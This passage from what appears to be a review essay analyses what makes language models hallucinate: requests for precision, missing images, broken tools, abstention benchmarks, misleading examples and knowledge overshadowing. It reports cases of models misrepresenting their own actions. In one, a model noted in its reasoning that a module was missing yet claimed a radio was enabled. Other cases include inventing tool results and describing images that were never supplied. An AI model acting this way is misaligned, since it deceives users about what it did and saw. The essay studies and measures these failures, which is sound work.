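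The request accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 15%, so the request was the better predictor of failure. These shares depend on the requests and models in the study. A benchmark made up entirely of requests for fictional JavaScript packages would have much less variation between requests, because nearly all of them would fail. The 34% also covers everything about a request, including what it asks for, so it doesn't mean that wording matters more than the choice of model. All 17 models had downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

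### Does asking for precision cause the error?

An exact answer can be wrong in more ways than a rough one. A full date is correct only if its year is correct, so

$$P(\text{full date correct}) \le P(\text{year correct})$$

This holds even if asking for precision has no effect on what the model can recall. A model that can recall the year Einstein was born, 1879, but not the day will answer correctly when asked for the year but may invent a day when asked for the full date. Asking for the full date is then a trigger, but only because it requires a detail the model can't recall.

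In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked models when and where prominent people were born and died. Only 38.4% of Ministral 3 3B's dates were correct as given, but 74.5% were correct when reduced to the year. In about 36% of cases, then, the model had the year right but added a day or month that was wrong or that the reference data couldn't confirm. For the larger Gemma 4 31B, the same change raised accuracy from 50.0% to 83.3%.

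The models gave these exact dates without any instruction about precision. Telling them to give only as much detail as they could reliably provide raised accuracy only slightly, from 38.4% to 39.3% for Ministral and from 50.0% to 56.9% for Gemma.

Training worked better. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and found the most exact value that at least 16 of them shared. If the answers gave different days but the same year, they trained the model to answer with the year. This raised Ministral's accuracy on dates to 69.5% for people who were not in the training data. The model's answers had therefore contained information about which details were reliable, although the model rarely used it when answering.

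None of this shows whether asking for a full date also makes a model more likely to get the year wrong. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) had models date the same events to the day, month and year, and found that they were best at years. They would be best at years whether or not asking for the full date made the year less accurate. A better test would ask for the year alone and for the full date of the same event, then compare only the years.

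Zhao, Tang and Qian came closer to changing one condition at a time in their study of references. They gave four models without search the same 144 questions, each under five sets of instructions. One set asked for five references, and another also required the references to come from a set range of years. With the date requirement, the share of references that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models almost always kept to the required years, so the references appeared to meet the request.

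The date restriction made the request more exact, but it also shifted the request towards papers the models were less likely to know, because all the ranges ended in 2025 and half covered five years or less. Testing a range of the same length in the 1990s would help separate the two effects. Some of the unmatched references may have been real papers missing from the databases, but references that clearly matched nothing also became more common, rising from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet.

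Asking for more structure didn't always lower the share of matched references. Another version of the prompt asked for eight references sorted into three or four approaches. The share rose to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Perhaps Claude could recall enough papers to fill the categories and Qwen couldn't.

Other evidence suggests that recent papers are the main difficulty. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on the same topics. When the prompt asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references were unmatched, compared with 55.0% when it asked for influential work of any date. Every model had a higher unmatched rate for recent work. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of references that were invented rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Part of that rise may come from models giving invented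 references recent dates.

Naser's percentages overstate the rate of fabrication. Of the references classed as hallucinated, 58.3% were so close to a real paper that they probably just missed the matching threshold, and only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Naser also argues that prompts cause the problem, because the models gave no references unless asked. But the prompts in that comparison told the models not to cite anything, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

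Repeating a request gives a better clue to whether a reference is real. In the same study, 88.9% of references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. The invented references changed from one attempt to the next, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai.

### Models that can search

If these errors come mainly from missing knowledge, looking up the answer should prevent most of them. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests models on Thai law, supports this. With a search tool, the 13 commercial models invented almost none of the legal sections they cited. Some small open models that rarely or never used the tool invented about a fifth of theirs.

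The strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, invented only 0.2% of their citations when they answered without searching. But the test counts a citation as invented only if the law or section doesn't exist. In a long law, a wrong section number will often match a real section, so the models could cite the wrong section more than 0.2% of the time.

A model that uses search can still copy details incorrectly, as the errors in page numbers for recent papers show. Models can also get web addresses wrong. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems that cite web pages. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these had probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

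The combined rate of invented addresses was 10.7% for two research agents and 4.8% for eight simpler search systems. Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems, so the combined rates don't show that research agents in general invent more addresses.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept suggesting addresses that the same tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were broken.

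## Prompts that ask for an answer when the needed input is missing

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, so the only good reply was to point out that the chart was missing. Its reasoning model o3 still gave a confident answer about the missing image 86.7% of the time, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5 登場* (2025). GPT-5 with reasoning did so 9% of the time.

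OpenAI suggests that earlier training taught models to answer this way. Reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and a confident answer may score higher than an admission of failure. When training GPT-5, the company instead rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The drop to 9% therefore shows that the model learned to handle a situation much like one it had trained on, and is weaker evidence about other kinds of missing information.

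### What a question reveals about its image

A model that accepts images converts them into tokens and processes them together with the text. If the image is missing, the model still predicts a likely reply from the text alone, which can contain many clues about the image. For example, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) includes the test question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The question implies that the image is a chest X-ray showing a fracture, so a broken rib is a reasonable guess.

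*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that models fill in the images that usually accompany such a question. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and possible images $v$, this amounts to

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_v \hat{p}(v \mid q)\; p(a \mid v, q)$$

where $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is how likely each image is, given the question. The reply reads like a description of an image because in training an image always came with the question, so the model never learned what to write without one. The account also predicts a bias. People tend to ask about images that show something noteworthy, so the filled-in image is more likely to show a disease than a typical scan would be. The formula describes the model's output and doesn't require it to form anything like a picture. Asadi and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on training, but neither they nor anyone else cited here has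 traced the mechanism inside a model.

Questions about an image can contain enough clues for a model to do well without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did this by learning the benchmark's patterns, so it could not do a radiologist's job.

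Models without such training also do better than chance. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of 1,042 microscopy questions without the images and 61.5% with them. Picking at random from five options would give 20%, so more than half of the model's advantage over chance came from the text. Across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain.

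*Seeing without Looking* (2026) goes further and questions whether a popular test needs vision at all. Deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered two small models' accuracy by only about 3%. But the models' task in that test is to say whether a given object is in the picture, and the remaining tokens may be enough to recognize it.

A model can answer correctly and still fabricate its evidence. Asadi and colleagues found that when models weren't given the image, they often described visual details that would have led to the answer instead of mentioning the clues in the question. The models wrote these descriptions in the same style as descriptions of real images.

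### How often models describe absent images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in 20 categories and sent them, without any images, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt.

The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that had not been provided, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

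Two small additions to the prompt sharply increased how often models answered confidently. One was an instruction, common in tests of vision models, to base statements on the visual evidence. With it, most models answered confidently 90–100% of the time. The other was the line "Number of attachments: 1", which was also a false premise because there was no attachment. Both additions count as triggers because the questions stayed the same.

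Models fabricated less often in chat apps than through developer APIs, perhaps because the apps have added safeguards. But adding the attachment line raised the apps' rates to similar levels.

GPT-5 was one of the models in this test, so OpenAI's 9% looks surprisingly low, but the two tests differed. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with reasoning, while Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's questions were all about charts, but Asadi and colleagues' questions ranged from X-rays to birds. They also counted every reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt, which could include some general answers that described no image. Nobody has run both sets of questions under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much each difference matters.

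The medical results fit the predicted bias towards noteworthy images. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing image, including a heart trace and a photo of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. However, the researchers told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed it towards an answer. The distribution of diagnoses is therefore more informative than how often the model gave one.

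### Missing files and failed tools

Models can also invent the results of tool calls, such as web searches. OpenAI disabled its models' browsing tools or made them return error codes, then measured how often the replies were deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, images removed | 87% | 9% |
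| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |

In one of OpenAI's examples, from before the new training, a user asked a model to switch on a Wi-Fi radio using a module from some code. The model noted in its reasoning that the module didn't exist and that it should explain this. It then fabricated an event by replying that the radio was now enabled. Missing knowledge can't explain the reply, because the model had already written down the problem.

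These tests deliberately create situations in which models are likely to fail. In a sample of conversations meant to represent normal ChatGPT use, o3 gave deceptive replies 4.8% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning did so 2.1% of the time.

A model can also invent the values it sends to a tool. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models requests that required a tool, such as booking a flight, and left a necessary detail out of some of them. Leaving out a detail reduced accuracy more than adding details or requiring a conversion did, because models tended to make up the missing value and call the tool anyway. The user may see the consequences without ever seeing the invented value.

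A model can also supply a wrong value when it has to convert an input into another form. One request was for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool accepted only coordinates. The model supplied a point about 260 kilometres from the town.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* describes Anthropic's tests for "input hallucinations", in which a model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the content of a missing input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely to do this than previous models.

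### Instructions that leave little room to abstain

Some prompts ask for an answer in a form that excludes "there is no image". *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked models which of four things was visible in an image that was not provided, and told them to reply with a single phrase. GPT-5 with reasoning chose a person's arm, Gemini 2.5 Pro a purple and white striped wall, and Mistral Medium a building. Qwen-Max answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not one of the options.

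This informal check used two questions and had no version that allowed the model to abstain, so it can't show that the format caused the answers. The benchmark scores in *Mirage* have the same problem. Several of those prompts told the model it must select exactly one option, so its answers show how well it can guess but not whether it would have abstained.

Asking openly for a guess has a different effect. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They conclude that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it acts as if an image exists, but answers more cautiously when it is asked to guess. Accuracy may also have fallen because the new line contradicted the existing instruction to answer from the image, or because it asked for a written reason. Wrong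 answers to a prompt that asks for a guess don't clearly count as fabrications, nor do wrong answers given under the scoring line that Kalai and colleagues added to SimpleQA.

Requests for short answers are more common in practice, since they save time and money. Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". The instructions to be brief made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a brief answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim.

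This is plausible because many of the questions came from satirical articles. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. A model can answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that the story is a joke. The result may not apply to ordinary questions, where a short answer can also contain fewer invented details.

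A confident user can have a similar effect. In another test, prompts presented a false or controversial claim either with doubt ("Could it be true that...") or with confidence ("I firmly believe that..."). Confident wording made 10 of the 17 models significantly less likely to reject the claim, by up to 15%. None of the three Claude models showed a significant effect. The doubtful and confident prompts may contain somewhat different claims. The test used one level of doubt and two of confidence, so there would have been twice as many confident prompts as doubtful ones if every claim had appeared once at each level, but there were 353 and 227. The five-level comparison by Sathyanathan and colleagues avoids this problem and shows an effect in the same direction.

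Le Jeune and colleagues work for Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems and so benefits when tests reveal problems. They have published their code and part of their data, so others can check the results. They tested only models without reasoning, all from 2025 or earlier.

Instructions can also push models towards abstaining. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older models 100 questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as an error. By default, the models never abstained. When told to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so every time and GPT-3.5 did so 62 times. The test shows that the models can follow the instruction, but not whether they can tell when to abstain, because a program that always abstained would also have scored 100.

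### Tests of abstention

A better test mixes questions that a model should answer with ones it shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises, lack context or concern matters of opinion. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions. The model that classified the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

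Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training for reasoning made models worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, which makes the comparison fairly convincing, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Letting one reasoning model reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which sometimes got worse.

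Models often invented the missing context. They also expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, as in the Wi-Fi example. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not abstain.

Newer models improved much less on this benchmark than on missing images. OpenAI reports a recall of 44% for o3 and 53% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and abstained on only 5%. Learning to notice a missing image evidently did not make it abstain whenever it lacked the answer. Size and general ability don't seem to solve the problem either, since *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

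*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question appeared once with the right answer among four options and once with that answer replaced by a wrong one. Both versions offered a fifth option, "I abstain from answering".

The table shows approximate results per 100 questions for five of the eight models, calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates. With the right answer gone, every reply except an abstention was wrong.

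| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong once the right answer was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 19 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 90 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 98 |

Wilcox and colleagues class every abstention as false if the right answer was listed. That seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know which answer is right should still abstain. Astra was right on about 34 of the 37 questions it answered, so it seems to have abstained mostly when it didn't know.

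Removing the right answer should then have made Astra abstain on nearly all of those questions too. But its abstentions rose by only 11 points, and its wrong answers rose from about 3 to 26, so even this cautious model often chose a wrong option when the right one was missing. These are rates of unfounded answers, not fabrication, because Astra was choosing from a list rather than inventing an answer. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

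### What abstaining costs

When the right answer was available, Astra gave about 24 fewer right answers than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and about 39 fewer wrong ones. With a penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer, their scores per 100 questions are

$$\text{Astra: } 34 - 3L \qquad \text{Sol: } 58 - 42L$$

These are equal when $L$ is about 0.6. Astra is the better choice if a wrong answer loses more than 0.6 points for each point gained from a right one. If some questions have no right option, the break-even penalty is lower.

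Abstaining is a worse outcome when the model has the information it needs to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), models answered questions using supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of the questions for which it had enough information, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Forcing a model to abstain more can also make it abstain when it shouldn't. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) steered models' hidden states in a direction associated with abstaining. Abstention rates rose to 88–98% on questions that called for abstention, but they also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on small talk. A Llama model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context.

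A model that is better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones can avoid some unnecessary abstentions without giving more unfounded answers. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. Gemini matched the answer key on 283 more answerable questions than Claude, but it also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. The two models wrongly abstained about equally often, and most of Claude's missing matches were answers worded differently from the key. Further training of three open models reduced both unfounded answers and unnecessary abstentions.

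In longer replies, a model can leave out a doubtful claim instead of refusing to answer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on typical ChatGPT prompts, gives 7.7 correct claims per response for o3, with 12.7% of claims incorrect, and 7.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, with 4.5% incorrect. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.5 fewer correct claims per response than o3 and about 0.8 fewer incorrect ones. The tradeoff was worse for GPT-5 without reasoning, which made 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and about 0.4 fewer incorrect ones.

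Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it answers from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. But it is less likely to invent missing inputs, so how it responds to an absent file is a poor guide to how it responds when it can't recall a fact.

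## Examples and familiar phrases that the answer continues

A model can give a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer, because the surrounding text makes another continuation more likely. People often put a few worked examples before a question to show the model the kind of answer they want. If the examples contain mistakes, the model may make similar ones. It can also continue a pattern from its training text that isn't in the prompt, such as a common pairing of words.

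### Known answers lost after wrong examples

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi and colleagues measured how often three small open models lose an answer they know. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, each made after three correct examples. They then asked each question again with different text in front of it:

- An instruction to give truthful and exact answers.
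- A plea for help from one of ten characters, such as a nervous granny or a bartender.
- A story, with spelling mistakes, about two students named Alice and Bob who need only half marks to pass a hard test.
- Three questions with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France or helium for the element with the symbol H.

The first three kinds of text also came with one correct example. The table shows the share of known answers that each model then got wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

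| Text before the question | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Plea from a character | 4.1% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Three wrong examples | 15.9% | 10.6% | 18.3% |

On a second dataset, Natural Questions, the models lost 8–12% of known answers after the instruction to be accurate and 16–24% after the wrong examples.

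The instruction to be accurate is a useful baseline because nothing in that prompt is misleading. The researchers had selected questions on which the model scored six out of six, so almost any change to the prompt could only lower the score. Subtracting the drop under that instruction from the drop under the wrong examples leaves about 4–15 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. This estimate is inexact because the two prompts differ in the number of examples as well as in their truth. Three new correct examples would be a closer control. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that correct examples can also hurt performance on logic and mathematics problems when the examples' inputs are changed but their answers are still right.

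In their follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues dropped the examples with wrong answers and added ordinary requests, including some modelled on real users' messages. The models still wrongly answered 4–5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and 7–11% of those in Natural Questions. Which questions they missed depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Of the questions that a model missed under at least one of two kinds of prompt, it missed only 29–47% under both. The researchers read 40 answers that they had counted as wrong and found only one that was essentially right, so strict scoring doesn't seem to explain the errors.

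The models seem to learn a kind of answer from the wrong examples and apply it to new questions. Gemma could name Bathsheba as Solomon's mother, but after three wrong examples it answered Mary. Llama named John F. Kennedy instead of Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of a united Germany. Neither wrong name appears in the examples, so the models did not copy them. They continued a pattern in which each question gets a wrong answer of the right type, which is in a sense both imitation and fabrication. The pattern is visible in the full prompt, but a reader who receives only the answer sees an ordinary false statement.

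It's debatable whether the models failed at their task. All three are base models, trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants, and after three wrong answers, a fourth is a reasonable prediction. Simhi and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with an instruction to be factual whatever problems the text contained. This corrected about half of Mistral's errors after wrong examples, but only 17–21% of Llama's and 9–15% of Gemma's. The same instruction corrected at most 3% of errors caused by missing knowledge, so the answers it restored had probably been available to the models all along.

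### Heads that copy

Attention heads, which move information between token positions, offer a possible mechanism. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated text. Suppose a story introduces "Ilse Brandt" and later repeats "Ilse". An induction head at the second "Ilse" attends to the token that followed the first and makes "Brandt" more likely. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13–15 such heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

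Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for heads that copy false labels in a similar way. They gave 11 models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, preceded by up to 40 labelled examples. Some prompts had correct labels. In others, the researchers had swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive sentence was labelled "negative". GPT-J, an open model from 2021, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples suggested, so it was following the pattern and not just making more random errors.

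The researchers then examined how the model's answer changed from layer to layer. A language model's last step turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Applying that step to the hidden state of an earlier layer gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped there. In GPT-J, correct and swapped examples led to similar accuracy through about the first 13 layers, then diverged. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy on the swapped prompts from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it on the correct ones by only 1.5 points. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked about as well. The gain was much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

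To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the examples labelled vegetables such as tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reached "beet", some heads attended to the label "sport" after the other vegetables. An ordinary induction head looks for the same token, whereas these heads look for the same category. The researchers scored each head as follows, where $a_i$ is its attention to the label of example $i$ and $k$ is the number of different labels:

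$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{same category}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{\text{other categories}} a_i$$

With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 on the other two labels scores $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. A head that puts 0.3 on each category's labels scores zero.

Removing GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples, averaged over 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped. This is causal evidence that these heads contribute to the gap, and it's more convincing because they were identified on a toy task. But most of the gap remains unexplained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. It also warns against removing such heads to make a model more truthful, because they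 contribute to useful abilities, such as adding numbers in base 8.

Copying heads don't account for every case in which a model goes along with its prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to a user's stated opinion, and none of them met the criteria for an induction head.

The swapped labels also involve less fabrication than the trivia answers. "Sport" is already in the prompt, and a user who labels every vegetable "sport" may want the next one labelled the same. The early layers did contain information about the true labels, since accuracy there was above chance with the words "positive" and "negative" but not with meaningless labels. However, this doesn't show that following the examples was a mistake.

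### Earlier mistakes and newer models

Most users don't write false examples on purpose, but a long conversation can contain earlier wrong answers. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, simulated conversations in which a model answered a series of factual questions on related topics. On Natural Questions, three open models were wrong 74% of the time after a wrong answer and 62% after a right one. On TriviaQA, the figures were 44% and 32%. The gap between the two error rates was 2–14 percentage points for GPT-5 and 4–10 for Claude Opus 4.5.

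These gaps don't show that one error caused the next. Neighbouring questions were about similar subjects, so a model that does badly on a subject would get several in a row wrong even if its earlier answers had no effect on later ones. The gaps shrank when the researchers shuffled the questions, but that would happen under either explanation. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after right and wrong answers, the difference was only about 3 points, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the subject matter.

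Earlier conversation affects some models far more than others. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) took questions that three small models had first answered correctly and asked each one again after different conversation histories. One model answered 42 of 46 correctly after a neutral exchange. After the full earlier conversation, it answered only 16 correctly, and 17 of its other answers were false. The other two models each lost three correct answers, dropping from 33 to 30 of 34 and from 30 to 27 of 31.

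In a harder test, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
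| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The wrong drafts hurt the stronger models much less. GPT-5's loss was smaller than the 7.7 points that one of the 13 problems is worth. Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, open models usually did worse than they did without it. In a number puzzle, the researchers compared the structure of solutions and found that attempts made with the wrong draft resembled it more closely than attempts made without it. These are reasoning errors, though, and a model that reuses a bad step in a calculation hasn't necessarily invented a fact.

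*Pigeonholing* (2026) argues that bad context can steer even initially confident models into mistakes. It cites low correlations between a model's accuracy on each problem with an error in the conversation and its accuracy without one. The correlation was low for GPT-4.1, at 0.13 after two earlier mistakes by the model, but it was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those two models mostly struggled with the same problems either way. A correlation also doesn't show how far accuracy fell.

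Larger models may not be better at resisting misleading examples. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 base models learned better from ordinary examples but were no better at resisting misleading ones. Removing the examples from a misleading prompt did more to restore answers that matched reality than removing any other part.

### When a common association wins

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues use the same term for a model's wrong answer if another wording of the question produces the right one. The rest of the Moses question is so familiar that the one word that doesn't fit has little effect, even though the question contains no example of a wrong pattern.

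Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe a similar failure in language models. They asked OLMo, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. If $A$ is the common condition (AI scientist) and $B$ the rarer one (female), overshadowing means that the model answers almost as if $B$ were missing:

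$$p(\text{answer} \mid A, B) \approx p(\text{answer} \mid A)$$

The OLMo example may not show a common fact crowding out a rare one, because the model may have learned few names of female AI scientists. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. A request for male nurses is a better example, since the data mentioned male nurses 5,124 times and female nurses 112,177 times. OLMo responded with names that included soccer players and a woman.

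To get more control, the researchers trained models on made-up facts. They wrote pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different answers, and made one kind 10 to 100 times more common than the other. They then measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question ($HR$) and how often it gave that answer to the common question, where it was correct ($RR$). The relative hallucination rate is $R = HR/RR$. For questions about when an event happened, Llama-2-7B's relative rate was 45.7% when common statements outnumbered rare ones 10 to 1, and 70.5% at 100 to 1. Every training statement was true within the invented world, so the models had not learned the errors from false text.

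### The law of overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the finding into three equations:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is relative popularity, the number of training statements of the common kind divided by the number of the rare kind. $S$ is the size of the model. $L$ is relative length, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the words that set the rare case apart. For example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". In that prompt, "singer" is one token out of seven, so $L = 7$. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. They varied one factor at a time, so the equations don't describe how the three factors combine.

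The figures for Llama-2-7B show how the first equation works. With logarithms to base 10, going from $P = 10$ to $P = 100$ adds exactly $\alpha$ to the rate, so $\alpha = 70.5 - 45.7 = 24.8$ points. The prediction for a ratio of 25 to 1 is then

$$45.7 + 24.8 \times \log_{10}\frac{25}{10} \approx 55.6\%$$

and the prediction for 50 to 1 is about 63.0%. The observed rates were 50.4% and 58.8%, so the line is 4 to 5 points too high in the middle. That is a relative error of 7–10%, similar to the average of 8.0% that Zhang and colleagues report when they use models trained on random tokens to predict the behavior of models fine-tuned on ordinary language. It's a fair approximation over this range, but it can't hold indefinitely. The same line passes 100% at a ratio of roughly 1,500 to 1.

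By the second equation, a model is more likely to overlook the rare condition when the prompt is padded with familiar material. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by asking GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box is to be alive. The model answered 0%. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, it answered 50%, as in the well-known thought experiment with a living cat. But the longer prompt also resembles the usual version more closely, so this one pair of prompts can't separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

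The evidence on size is less convincing. The 2024 study compared five Pythia models trained in the same way, and the average rate rose only from 77.3% in the smallest (160 million parameters) to 82.1% in the largest (2.8 billion). Most of the larger models in both studies came from other families, which differ in more than size, and none had more than 13 billion parameters.

These rates also don't show whether a model could have given the rare answer. A decoding method from the 2025 study provides some evidence that it could. The method hides the rare condition, computes the next-token probabilities again, and favors tokens that the condition made more likely:

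$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the condition})$$

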